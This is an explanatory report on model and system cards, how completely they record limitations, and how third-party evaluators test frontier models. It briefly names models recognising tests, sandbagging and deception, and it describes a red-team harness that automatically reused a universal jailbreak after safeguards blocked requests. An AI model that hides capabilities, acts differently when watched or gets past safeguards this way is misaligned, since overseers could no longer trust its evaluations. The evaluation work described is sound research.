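# Independent evaluation of AI models and the reliability of the limitations that model cards report

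## What is a model card, and what counts as a known limitation?

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model, describing the model's intended uses, test results and known limitations. A system card is longer and also covers the safeguards around the model, the safety tests and the developer's reasons for releasing it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, all publish such documents. A hospital deciding whether to let a model summarise patient notes can check the card for the errors to expect. An official worried about biological weapons can use the same card to learn what the model still cannot do.

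### The 2018 proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "model card" and the first template for one. The nine researchers, eight of them at Google, presented the paper at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in January 2019. They proposed that anyone releasing a trained model attach a record of one or two pages. They complained that developers released models with very little information about where they failed, so failures were discovered only after they had harmed people. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

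Model cards follow reporting practices from older industries. Electronics makers publish datasheets showing how a component performs under different test conditions. In 1998, after drugs tested only on men had led to overdoses in women, the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring trial results by age, race and gender. Mitchell and colleagues applied this approach to AI models. An average score can hide a group for whom the model barely works, so a card should give results for each group, with a confidence interval to show how precise each figure is.

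"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a template with nine sections: Model Details, Intended Use, Factors, Metrics, Evaluation Data, Training Data, Quantitative Analyses, Ethical Considerations, and Caveats and Recommendations. Limitations have no section of their own and appear in several of these. Intended Use includes a list of out-of-scope uses, modeled on warning labels on food and toys, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). Under Factors, the card's writer lists the conditions likely to affect performance, then the conditions actually tested, and explains any difference between the two lists. Ethical Considerations covers foreseeable harms, including those whose likelihood is unknown. Any other limitations, such as groups of people missing from the test data, go under Caveats and Recommendations.

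The sample card for a smile detector, for example, rules out using the detector to read emotions. It lists race and skin type among the factors likely to matter but reports results only by age and gender, because the public photo collection used for the evaluation had no labels for the other factors. The card repeats this gap under Caveats. The results also show that when the detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups.

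Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on "the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent them from misleading readers, whether deliberately or not. They recommended outside audits and adversarial testing as complements.

### From two pages to three hundred

In February 2022, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues at Meta proposed "System Cards" in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*. These cards describe the product around a model, showing how its components interact and what each does with people's data. Meta intended them for the "everyday users" of its ranking and recommendation services, according to *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022). OpenAI adopted the term for documents that put more emphasis on safety. A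 footnote to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which describes OpenAI's 2023 image generator, credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, show why developers began documenting whole systems rather than models alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as one model in two configurations. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has fewer safeguards and goes to approved users. Tests of the model without safeguards would be a poor guide to what a member of the public could get Fable to do.

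Model cards have grown longer as their subject has expanded. *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers by Workroom Productions, counts six pages of assessment in Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5 (June 2024) and more than 200 in its card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published two months later, is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer reads every such card but admitted to skipping parts of this one.

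Google has kept to a shorter form, which it describes on its *Model cards* page as "simple, structured overviews". Its cards have a "Known Limitations" section. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, that section is a single paragraph that mentions hallucinations (invented facts), occasional slowness and the date when the model's knowledge ends, then refers readers to the previous model's card for more. Readers therefore can't reliably tell what a document contains from its title. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a study of what developers and outsiders report, also notes that even widely used model cards and system cards differ, particularly in the evaluations they include.

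Anthropic has since added a third document, the risk report, in which a developer argues, with evidence, that its models pose a stated level of risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) avoided the established term, "safety case", because it might imply that the company had met a target fixed in advance, whereas they meant only to describe the risk as they found it. The first regular edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), followed in February 2026, with a new one due every three to six months. While a system card accompanies one release and explains what the new model changes, the risk report covers all the company's models, including those it runs only internally, as well as its security and safeguards. For each danger, Anthropic estimates both the risk that its own systems add to everyone else's and the risk if the whole industry behaved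 as it does. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

The developer writes all three documents, but the intended readers differ. Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for a wide public, from engineers to people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek redress. Governments later became part of the audience. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and inappropriate uses. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) cited that promise in April 2025, after Google had released the model without a card. Risk reports suit specialists such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and reviewed the 2025 pilot. For readers with less time, Anthropic (2026) condenses each system card into a few plain-language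 paragraphs on its Transparency Hub.

### Who ran the test

First-party evaluation is testing by the model's developer. Third-party evaluation is testing by another body, such as a government institute, a university or a specialist firm. A developer's model card can contain results from both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house, but it also has sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by a company called Andon Labs. The developer still decides how to present these third-party results.

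The distinction matters because readers can seldom check one party's score against another's. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database of about 102,000 published results and marked the source of each, using "collaborative" for work that falls between the two categories. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard test), only one party had reported a score.

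### Five kinds of limitation statement

The phrase "known limitation" covers statements that need quite different evidence. The cards of 2026 contain at least five kinds.

| Kind | What the developer is stating | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness statement | The model does something badly | GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely (OpenAI) |
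| Capability-limit statement | The model cannot do something | Two GPT-5.6 models could not carry out a complete cyberattack on a hardened target by themselves (OpenAI) |
| Statement of what went untested | Nobody ran a particular test | Claude Haiku 5.5 had only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons, none with human experts or participants (Anthropic) |
| Measurement caveat | A score means less than it seems to, or something else | Error rates on deliberately difficult prompts do not represent GPT-5.6's ordinary traffic (OpenAI) |
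| Judgement of remaining risk | With safeguards in place, the danger is at a certain level | Catastrophic risk from releasing Claude Opus 4.8 remains low (Anthropic) |

An outsider with access to the model can usually check a weakness statement by giving the model similar tasks and counting the failures. A capability limit is harder to check because it covers everything the model might do with better prompts, better tools or more attempts. Repeated failures can't fully prove such a limit, since a single success would refute it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports only that the models were unable to complete such attacks "in cybersecurity testing". Concluding from test results that a model cannot do something is an inference, and it often depends on a threshold that the developer chose. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test made from engineering problems that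 Anthropic's own staff had solved. The company expects a model able to replace its researchers to score about 85%, and it cites the gap as one reason for concluding that Opus 5.5 could not replace them.

Measurement caveats are about the test more than the model. For example, in its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is being tested, limits what the results show about the model's behaviour outside the test. Judgements of remaining risk depend on all the other kinds of statement and on assumptions about attackers and safeguards, so no single experiment can confirm such a judgement.

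The same finding can also belong to two kinds at once. Experts who probed Claude Opus 5.5 on biology found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without expertise did not notice. Biologists would want these weaknesses fixed, but Anthropic relies on them to conclude that the model cannot replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. Improving the model in these areas would therefore remove part of the case that it is safe.

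### Errors in opposite directions

If a developer's list of weaknesses is incomplete, readers overestimate the model and rely on it for tasks where it fails. A false capability-limit statement leads them to underestimate the model and overlook the danger, and the developer may release it with safeguards too weak for what it can do. Such estimates can affect which restrictions a model gets. Anthropic, for example, judged Claude Haiku 5.5 to be well below Claude Opus 5.5 at developing new biological weapons, and released it without the broader restrictions on biology research that it applies to Opus 5.5. If the automated tests missed some of Haiku 5.5's ability in this area, the model lacks restrictions that it needs.

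Too little elicitation can cause both errors, even though they point in opposite directions. Elicitation is the work of drawing out the best performance, or the worst failure, that a model can produce, and it takes time and skill. Testers who stop early find fewer failures and fewer successes at dangerous tasks, so their results show only the minimum of each. Stopping early therefore makes a model look both more reliable and less dangerous, which suits a company that wants to sell the model and release it soon, though this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

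Developers sometimes err on the side of caution. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes its threshold for significantly helping people make known chemical or biological weapons, but it treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as though it does and adds safeguards to match. If the model does not pass the threshold, legitimate users have some requests refused unnecessarily, but no one is left unaware of a danger.

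### Recorded, true, certain, current

Asking only whether a developer disclosed a limitation is not enough, because the developer may have overlooked it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, rated the risk of its models helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". But Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests were off on platforms where contractors chatted with Claude to provide feedback for training. The report did not record this limitation because it had not considered those platforms at all, as Anthropic later acknowledged, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

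A published statement can be wrong. After accounting for the gap, Anthropic revised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. By the company's own later judgement, the original assessment was too favourable when it was published.

A statement can also be true but rest on little evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic assessed an unreleased system called Model 2 and said it was less confident than in earlier risk reports. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company's most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Readers therefore need to know whether the tests behind a developer's conclusion could have overturned it.

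A reported limitation can also become outdated. The second sample card by Mitchell and colleagues covers a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but by version 5 its developers had made the results much more even. An accurate warning about version 1 would therefore misinform anyone using version 5, which is why Mitchell and colleagues wanted a new card with every release. Google DeepMind also allows for changes between releases, noting in its *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card (2026) that it may update its cards "from time to time".

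## How completely do model cards record limitations?

Researchers usually measure the completeness of model cards by counting which topics appear in a sample of them. This shows which cards omit limitations, but not whether the limitations listed in the others are real or are the ones that matter most to users. The results also depend heavily on what the researchers chose to count. Two surveys of the same website, three months apart, produced figures of 0.3% and 17.4%.

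### Surveys of shared models

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models for others to download. It displays each model's description file under the label "Model card" without checking the contents.

*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) examined 132 documents: 50 from Hugging Face, 24 from the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 from companies and, for comparison, 30 descriptions of GitHub models that did not mention model cards. The researchers first tried to judge how well each document covered a topic, but their raters disagreed too often. They instead used 22 yes-or-no questions about whether information was present, without judging whether it was correct. Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32% described a situation in which people should not use the model, and 35% discussed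 bias or ethics.

In this survey, a card could get a yes for giving very little information. One company's card counted as discussing ethics because its developers wrote that they had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, though they did not explain what they had left out or whether it had worked. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which detects people, bags and faces in images, is far more useful. It warns of problems with objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, more than 20% hidden or poorly lit. The survey could also miss limitations that developers had disclosed elsewhere. Forty-five of the documents linked to an academic paper without summarising it, and raters ignored such links unless the card made clear what readers would find there.

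Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues collected every card on Hugging Face in July 2022 for *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023). About 60% of the site's 55,280 models had no card. The researchers drew a random sample of 378 cards from the rest, and two of them sorted the sections by hand into the categories of the 2018 template, adding five categories of their own. "Caveats and Recommendations", the template's section for limitations that fit nowhere else, appeared in one card (0.3%), and "Ethical Considerations" appeared no more often.

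In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) used an automated keyword search to identify the sections of all 32,111 cards on the site in October 2022. They found a limitations section in 17.4% of cards and a training section in 74.3%. The difference between 0.3% and 17.4% is probably due more to the method than to any change on the site. The 2018 template has no section called "Limitations", so a search for its headings can miss sections that a keyword search finds. The higher figure is therefore the better estimate of how often developers wrote about limitations under a separate heading.

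Popular models had fuller cards. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section, compared with 22.1% of the top 1,000. In the top 1,000, the section averaged 151 words, nearly as long as the one on training. Across the whole site, 30.1% of limitations sections discussed flaws in the training data and 27.2% discussed flaws in the model, such as a maximum input length. In the top 100, 89.2% of limitations sections included a disclaimer, for example that the model was "not intended for production", which warns readers without telling them where the model fails.

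Liang and colleagues also tested whether a detailed card attracts users. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one, and a Hugging Face employee on the team wrote new cards for them, spending about 40 minutes on each. They then compared the change in weekly downloads with that of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2%, no more than in the comparison group.

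Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. But the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads, and it would have reduced downloads of the comparison models too. The experiment is weak evidence that a good card increases downloads. It also can't separate the effect of the limitations section from the effect of the rest of the new card.

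### Larger developers and newer models

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) used a finer scale, rating each of 11 topics in 100 Hugging Face model cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture and its evaluation metrics, and about 60% covered uses the model was not suited for. Many cards mentioned limitations, but few described them in detail. The researchers also counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so searching for particular headings is unreliable.

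In a second exercise, Mamirov and colleagues scored the public documentation of 50 models, including those of the largest developers. A program searched the web for evidence on each item, and three language models voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or absent. The scorecard has no general item for limitations, but it has several for particular weaknesses. Together, the 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points for their documentation of deceptive behaviour and 124 of 200 for that of hallucinations, which are among the best-known failings of language models. Some of the 50 models work with images, so a few items may fit them poorly.

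xAI, the maker of Grok, was among the leaders on this scorecard, with about 80%. In the same month it came joint last in a better-known ranking, with 14 points out of 100. The ranking is the work of Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, who scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of their marks for critical risks and safety tests. The index gives most of its points for other matters, such as training data, computing power, and how people use the model after release. A company can therefore document its safety tests fairly well while disclosing almost nothing else, and a single transparency score doesn't reveal how well it reports limitations.

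The average index score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the items and added companies, including xAI, that they had not scored before. Six companies did not submit a report, so the researchers gathered the information themselves.

The 2025 edition also reveals less about limitations than earlier editions, which had a separate group of items on them. Wan and colleagues merged that group into one on risks. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, scored OpenAI's o3 model in its *OpenAI Transparency Report*. OpenAI earned one point for naming the risks it had considered and another for publishing test results on them. A company can earn both points without listing the tasks its model does badly, even though the definition of "risks" includes harm from functions a model cannot perform. OpenAI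 did not earn the point for letting outsiders reproduce its risk tests, because the code it had released did not cover all of them.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* shows change over time more clearly. It scores 186 reports that developers published at release, and 183 later sources, mostly by outsiders, on seven topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. A report got 0 for a topic it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for results explained in enough detail to interpret. A sentence such as "Our model can exhibit X", a common way to state a limitation, scored 1.

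Developers' reports averaged 0.72 and outside evaluations averaged 2.62. This comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because outside papers were included because they evaluated one of these topics, while developers' reports counted even if they evaluated none. The trend within a single company avoids that problem. Meta scored 3 on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, and no more than 1 for any of the four later releases in the study. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* found similar trends in Google's and Anthropic's reports. Across all developers, reporting on emissions also declined after the third quarter of 2023. These scores stop in 2025, before the longest system cards appeared.

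### Chemical and biological tests

A long document can still omit what readers need to judge a result. STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is a 2025 checklist for reporting question-and-answer tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It was developed in consultation with experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 items cover six areas: the threat the test relates to, how the test was built and marked, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's scores, the human or other scores used for comparison, and the interpretation of the results. Some items are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

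*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three researchers, who had all helped write the standard, chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, and invited each company to challenge the results. For 16 of the 23 items, at least one report met the item in full or in part. No report met any of the other seven.

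All three developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. The table compares what each developer reported about this test and about its chemical and biological tests in general.

| Information | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items met at least partly for a single test | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 | At most 5 of 19 |
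| Confidence intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human experts' scores on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| An example question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Concrete results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

These omissions can change how a reader understands a score. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on the virology test, the same as its earlier model o1, which suggests that o3 was no more capable. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which makes the test, later gave both models a harder version that required identifying every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But OpenAI could have warned readers that an easy format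 might hide an improvement.

Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the other three. Readers who saw only the original chart could tell that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level.

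The last two rows of the table matter most for statements about the limits of a model's capabilities, which depend on thorough elicitation and on tests that could have overturned them. Anthropic came closest to specifying results that would have changed its conclusion. It published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how it would combine results from several tests into an overall judgement.

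The sample is small, with only three reports from one season on one kind of danger. Reed and colleagues also believe that reports have become more detailed over time.

### Cards drafted by language models

If developers neglect model cards because writing them takes time, a language model could draft them. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested this on 48 popular models that already had long cards written by people. Their program, MCGenie, wrote a new card for each model from its accompanying files and papers. A panel of other language models checked the new cards against those sources and found no factual errors in 26 of them. The other 22 typically had one section with an error.

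The program did worse on limitations. It left the caveats section empty in 12 cards, compared with three of the human-written ones. It did slightly better on out-of-scope uses, with 16 empty entries compared with 19. The program also made plausible claims that the source material did not support, which accounted for about 23% of the errors that the panel found. When Toma and colleagues removed different kinds of source in turn, removing the research papers changed the cards most.

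*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, covering 2,541 models and datasets, each with a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. The researchers had ten language models write cards from the papers alone, then compared these with reference cards drawn from all three sources. The best language model left out 21% of the fields in the reference model cards. On average, the ten filled more than 70% of the fields on basic details and performance, but fewer than half of those on ethical considerations.

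Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why model cards are incomplete. One is the amount of information in the sources, which explained 31% of the variation in completeness. The other is that language models overlook facts scattered through long documents. The best model barely improved when the researchers gave it all three sources.

A better language model could fix the second problem but not the first. The reference cards were also machine-drafted from the same documents, and people checked a sample. If a limitation is missing from the paper, the repository and the web page, it is missing from the reference card too, and a generated card is not penalized for omitting it. A perfect score would mean only that the card repeats what the developers had already written. If nobody has tested a medical model on children, a summary of its paper might point out that results for children are missing,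 but it can't report how often the model fails on them until someone runs the test.

### Why limitations go unrecorded

Testing a model takes far more work than writing its card. Liang and colleagues needed 40 minutes to write a card from information that already existed. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* reports interviews from September 2025 with people at commercial and non-profit developers. One person at a company described designing new evaluations as "incredibly time consuming", and one at a non-profit said it lacked the research staff. Another interviewee argued that bias depends so much on context that some kinds have no tests. Some limitations are therefore missing from cards because developers never measured them.

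Developers have stopped publishing some things that they used to report, most clearly emissions, so cost does not explain every omission. One interviewee from a company said that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that developers often run evaluations only if these "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. The researchers did not intend the interviews to be representative, and they asked about social impacts rather than limitations in general. But the interviewees were speaking against their own interest, which makes their accounts more credible than speculation about motives.

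The evidence on competition is less direct. Mamirov and colleagues argue that companies rushing to release models give documentation lower priority, and that detailed disclosure could expose their methods to rivals, but they did not measure either effect. One non-profit developer said that some providers of computing power, for competitive reasons, would not reveal even the zip code of a data centre, which made it hard to work out a model's environmental impact.

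The evidence on legal exposure is also indirect. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* found that reporting was weakest where bad results could cause reputational or regulatory trouble, and it recommends reducing that risk for developers who publish. However, one interviewee gave regulatory compliance as a reason to run evaluations. Regulation may therefore lead companies to test more while making them more cautious about what they publish.

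Encouraging developers to write model cards without requiring them to seems to achieve little. Hugging Face promoted model cards and offered training materials, yet Bhat and colleagues found that its cards were on average no more informative than GitHub descriptions that never mentioned model cards. They had more success with a tool that displays the template's empty sections beside the code while a developer is building the model. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, people using the tool thought more deliberately about ethical concerns. The study was too small to show whether the habit would last under commercial deadlines.

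Customers may have more influence. The three highest scorers in the 2025 index, IBM (95), Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers, which finished in the middle, want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top. This pattern fits the interviewee's remark about product adoption. However, companies that put more work into their submissions also scored higher, so the scores partly reflect effort.

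Developers sometimes have the information and choose not to publish it. In its submission to the index, OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" to many items without giving a reason. Reed and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for gaps in reports on chemical and biological tests. Details of elicitation could help attackers or have commercial value, and sample questions could reveal dangerous information. Published questions could also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory.

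Developers withhold more from their reports than these concerns justify. A developer can remove the name of a pathogen from a sample question, and publishing one question out of a hundred spoils very little of the test. When details are too sensitive to publish, Reed and colleagues recommend that the developer show them in full to an independent body, which can then state publicly whether the developer followed good practice.

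## What does an independent evaluation involve?

In an independent, or third-party, evaluation, the evaluator first chooses a claim to test, agrees on terms with the developer and gets access to the model. The evaluator then selects the tasks and the harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control loop through which the model carries out a task. After running the model, the evaluator reads the records of what it did, drafts a report, often lets the developer review it, and publishes it.

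METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 is a typical case. METR (2026) published its summary on 22 September, the day Anthropic released the model. The evaluators wanted to know how much Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. A model that does much of this research could speed up the development of its successors, leaving less time to test each one.

### Who does the testing

METR focuses on what models can do with little human supervision, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among its past partners. Apollo Research looks for deception and deliberate underperformance. SecureBio, which makes the Virology Capabilities Test, specialises in biological risks. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release. University groups also build and run tests. Artificial Analysis, a company,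 and Epoch AI, a research institute, publish comparisons, mostly of models already on the market.

Most evaluators have only the access that any customer has, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for stricter outside checks on AI companies. They can test a public model without permission or a deadline, and other people can repeat the tests. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the filters on a released product can hide what the underlying model can do. Usage limits can also stop evaluators from making enough attempts for a reliable result, and users already have the model by the time evaluators find a danger.

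When an evaluation takes place before release, the developer can still act on the findings and can give evaluators versions of the model without the usual restrictions. In return, evaluators accept short deadlines and the developer's conditions. The model may also change between the test and the release.

Models with downloadable weights are easier to test without the developer's help, because anyone can run and modify them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published since March 2023. Twelve came from partnerships with developers, and the three that METR carried out alone all covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their weights.

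### Choosing the claim

METR assessed whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Tests of the model provide evidence about what it could do for researchers, but little about how fast Anthropic had been working in earlier months. Judging that requires information from inside the company. METR did not try to verify whether the model stayed below the thresholds in Anthropic's policies, or to assess its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

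The claim that an evaluation tests affects which harness the evaluator chooses. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) covers claims about what a model can do, how it compares with other models, and how well its safeguards hold up.

OpenAI recommends testing a model's capabilities with the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably put together. A model might fail at a long cyberattack only because its harness doesn't retain earlier steps. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the relevant details available. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A claim that a model can't do something therefore needs a test with this kind of strong setup and a budget large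 enough for the score to stop rising.

Comparing models requires uniform conditions. If evaluators tune a separate harness for each model, they can't tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the models and how much from the tuning. They therefore fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one harness or a small set chosen in advance. OpenAI cites METR's measurement of time horizons as an example. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the tasks take humans. When METR added tasks and switched to new testing software, it retested models under the new setup to keep their results comparable. A model can still be capable of more than it shows under uniform conditions, so a low score in a comparison is weak evidence of a capability limit.

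Testing safeguards requires a harness designed to attack them. In the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of GPT-5.5, experts found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that got the model to answer all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted the pattern automatically and kept using it after the safeguards blocked a request. Testing with only simple prompts would have shown only whether the safeguards resist simple prompts. However, an unrealistically large testing budget makes an attack look more likely or more severe than it is. The evaluator therefore has to decide which attackers the safeguards are supposed to stop.

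In these recommendations, OpenAI does not try to settle how outsiders should test a model's tendencies, such as going beyond what a user asked for. Yet many weakness statements describe such tendencies. A harness that lets a model work for longer may also change how it misbehaves, so the setup that best reveals an ability may not be the best one for measuring a tendency.

OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex. This is reasonable, since many users work through Codex, but it gives the company some influence over how others test its products.

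### Terms and access

Before testing starts, the evaluator and the developer agree on payment, confidentiality and who may change or block the report. METR evaluated Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. It accepts no compensation for such work, but companies give it model access and free tokens, which it also uses for its own research. METR (2026) signed a standard non-disclosure agreement for its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Brundage and colleagues found that the public rarely sees the terms of these contracts.

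Access means more than permission to use the model. Charnock and colleagues divide it into access to the model, information about the model, and time. They describe three depths of model access:

- With *black-box* access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
- *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it, which means training it further on the evaluator's own examples.
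- *White-box* access allows evaluators to inspect and change the model's internal states as it works.

Deeper access can help evaluators find behaviour that is hard to find by prompting alone. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who collects 100 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to choose each next token, can help evaluators estimate the chance of a short answer without waiting for it to appear. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model has but does not normally show. With white-box access, evaluators can look for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal states.

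Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels, which they abbreviate as AL.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What evaluators can find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including earlier versions, versions trained without refusals, written reasoning, and filters that evaluators can switch off | System prompt, outline of training topics, the developer's assertions about its own tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Obvious vulnerabilities and a rough idea of capabilities |
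| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the responses of safety filters | Adds settings used in the product and detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Better estimates of the most a model can do, and more hidden weaknesses in its safeguards |
| AL3 | Adds full access to internal states and safety filters, and more flexible fine-tuning | Adds detailed breakdowns of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Dangerous abilities that prompting misses, and whether the developer's reported results are correct |

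More of one kind of access does not fully make up for a lack of another. For example, a complete description of the training data may not help an evaluator find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) by sending prompts, and internal test reports are of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them.

METR had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. That is half the minimum for AL1, the lowest level, so the evaluation was too short to meet it. Charnock and colleagues took that minimum from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR still had more time than the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, who had about a week in 2025.

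Charnock and colleagues worked from published information, so developers may have granted more access than was publicly reported. Their case for white-box testing comes from research on open models, and they found no sign that outside evaluators had tried it on a closed one. They acknowledge that deeper access increases the risk of leaks, since even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Still, they think companies could grant AL2 safely now.

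An evaluator may rely more on information from the developer than on its own tests. METR (2026) published a summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 three weeks before the one on Opus 5.5. Anthropic again gave METR 10 business days of API access, this time with the model's reasoning visible. It also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR based its assessment mainly on this information and on earlier trends, supplemented by a small set of its own tests.

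### Choosing tasks

METR tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests conceptual reasoning using a collection of rated arguments. The two cover different parts of a researcher's job, since the speedrun has a result that anyone can measure, while judging an argument is closer to deciding which research idea is worth pursuing.

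Good tasks take a long time to build. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with three weeks or less can rarely design new tests, or even adapt old ones and repeat failed runs. They therefore depend on tasks that they or others prepared earlier. A model may have memorised public tasks or be able to find the answers online, so OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

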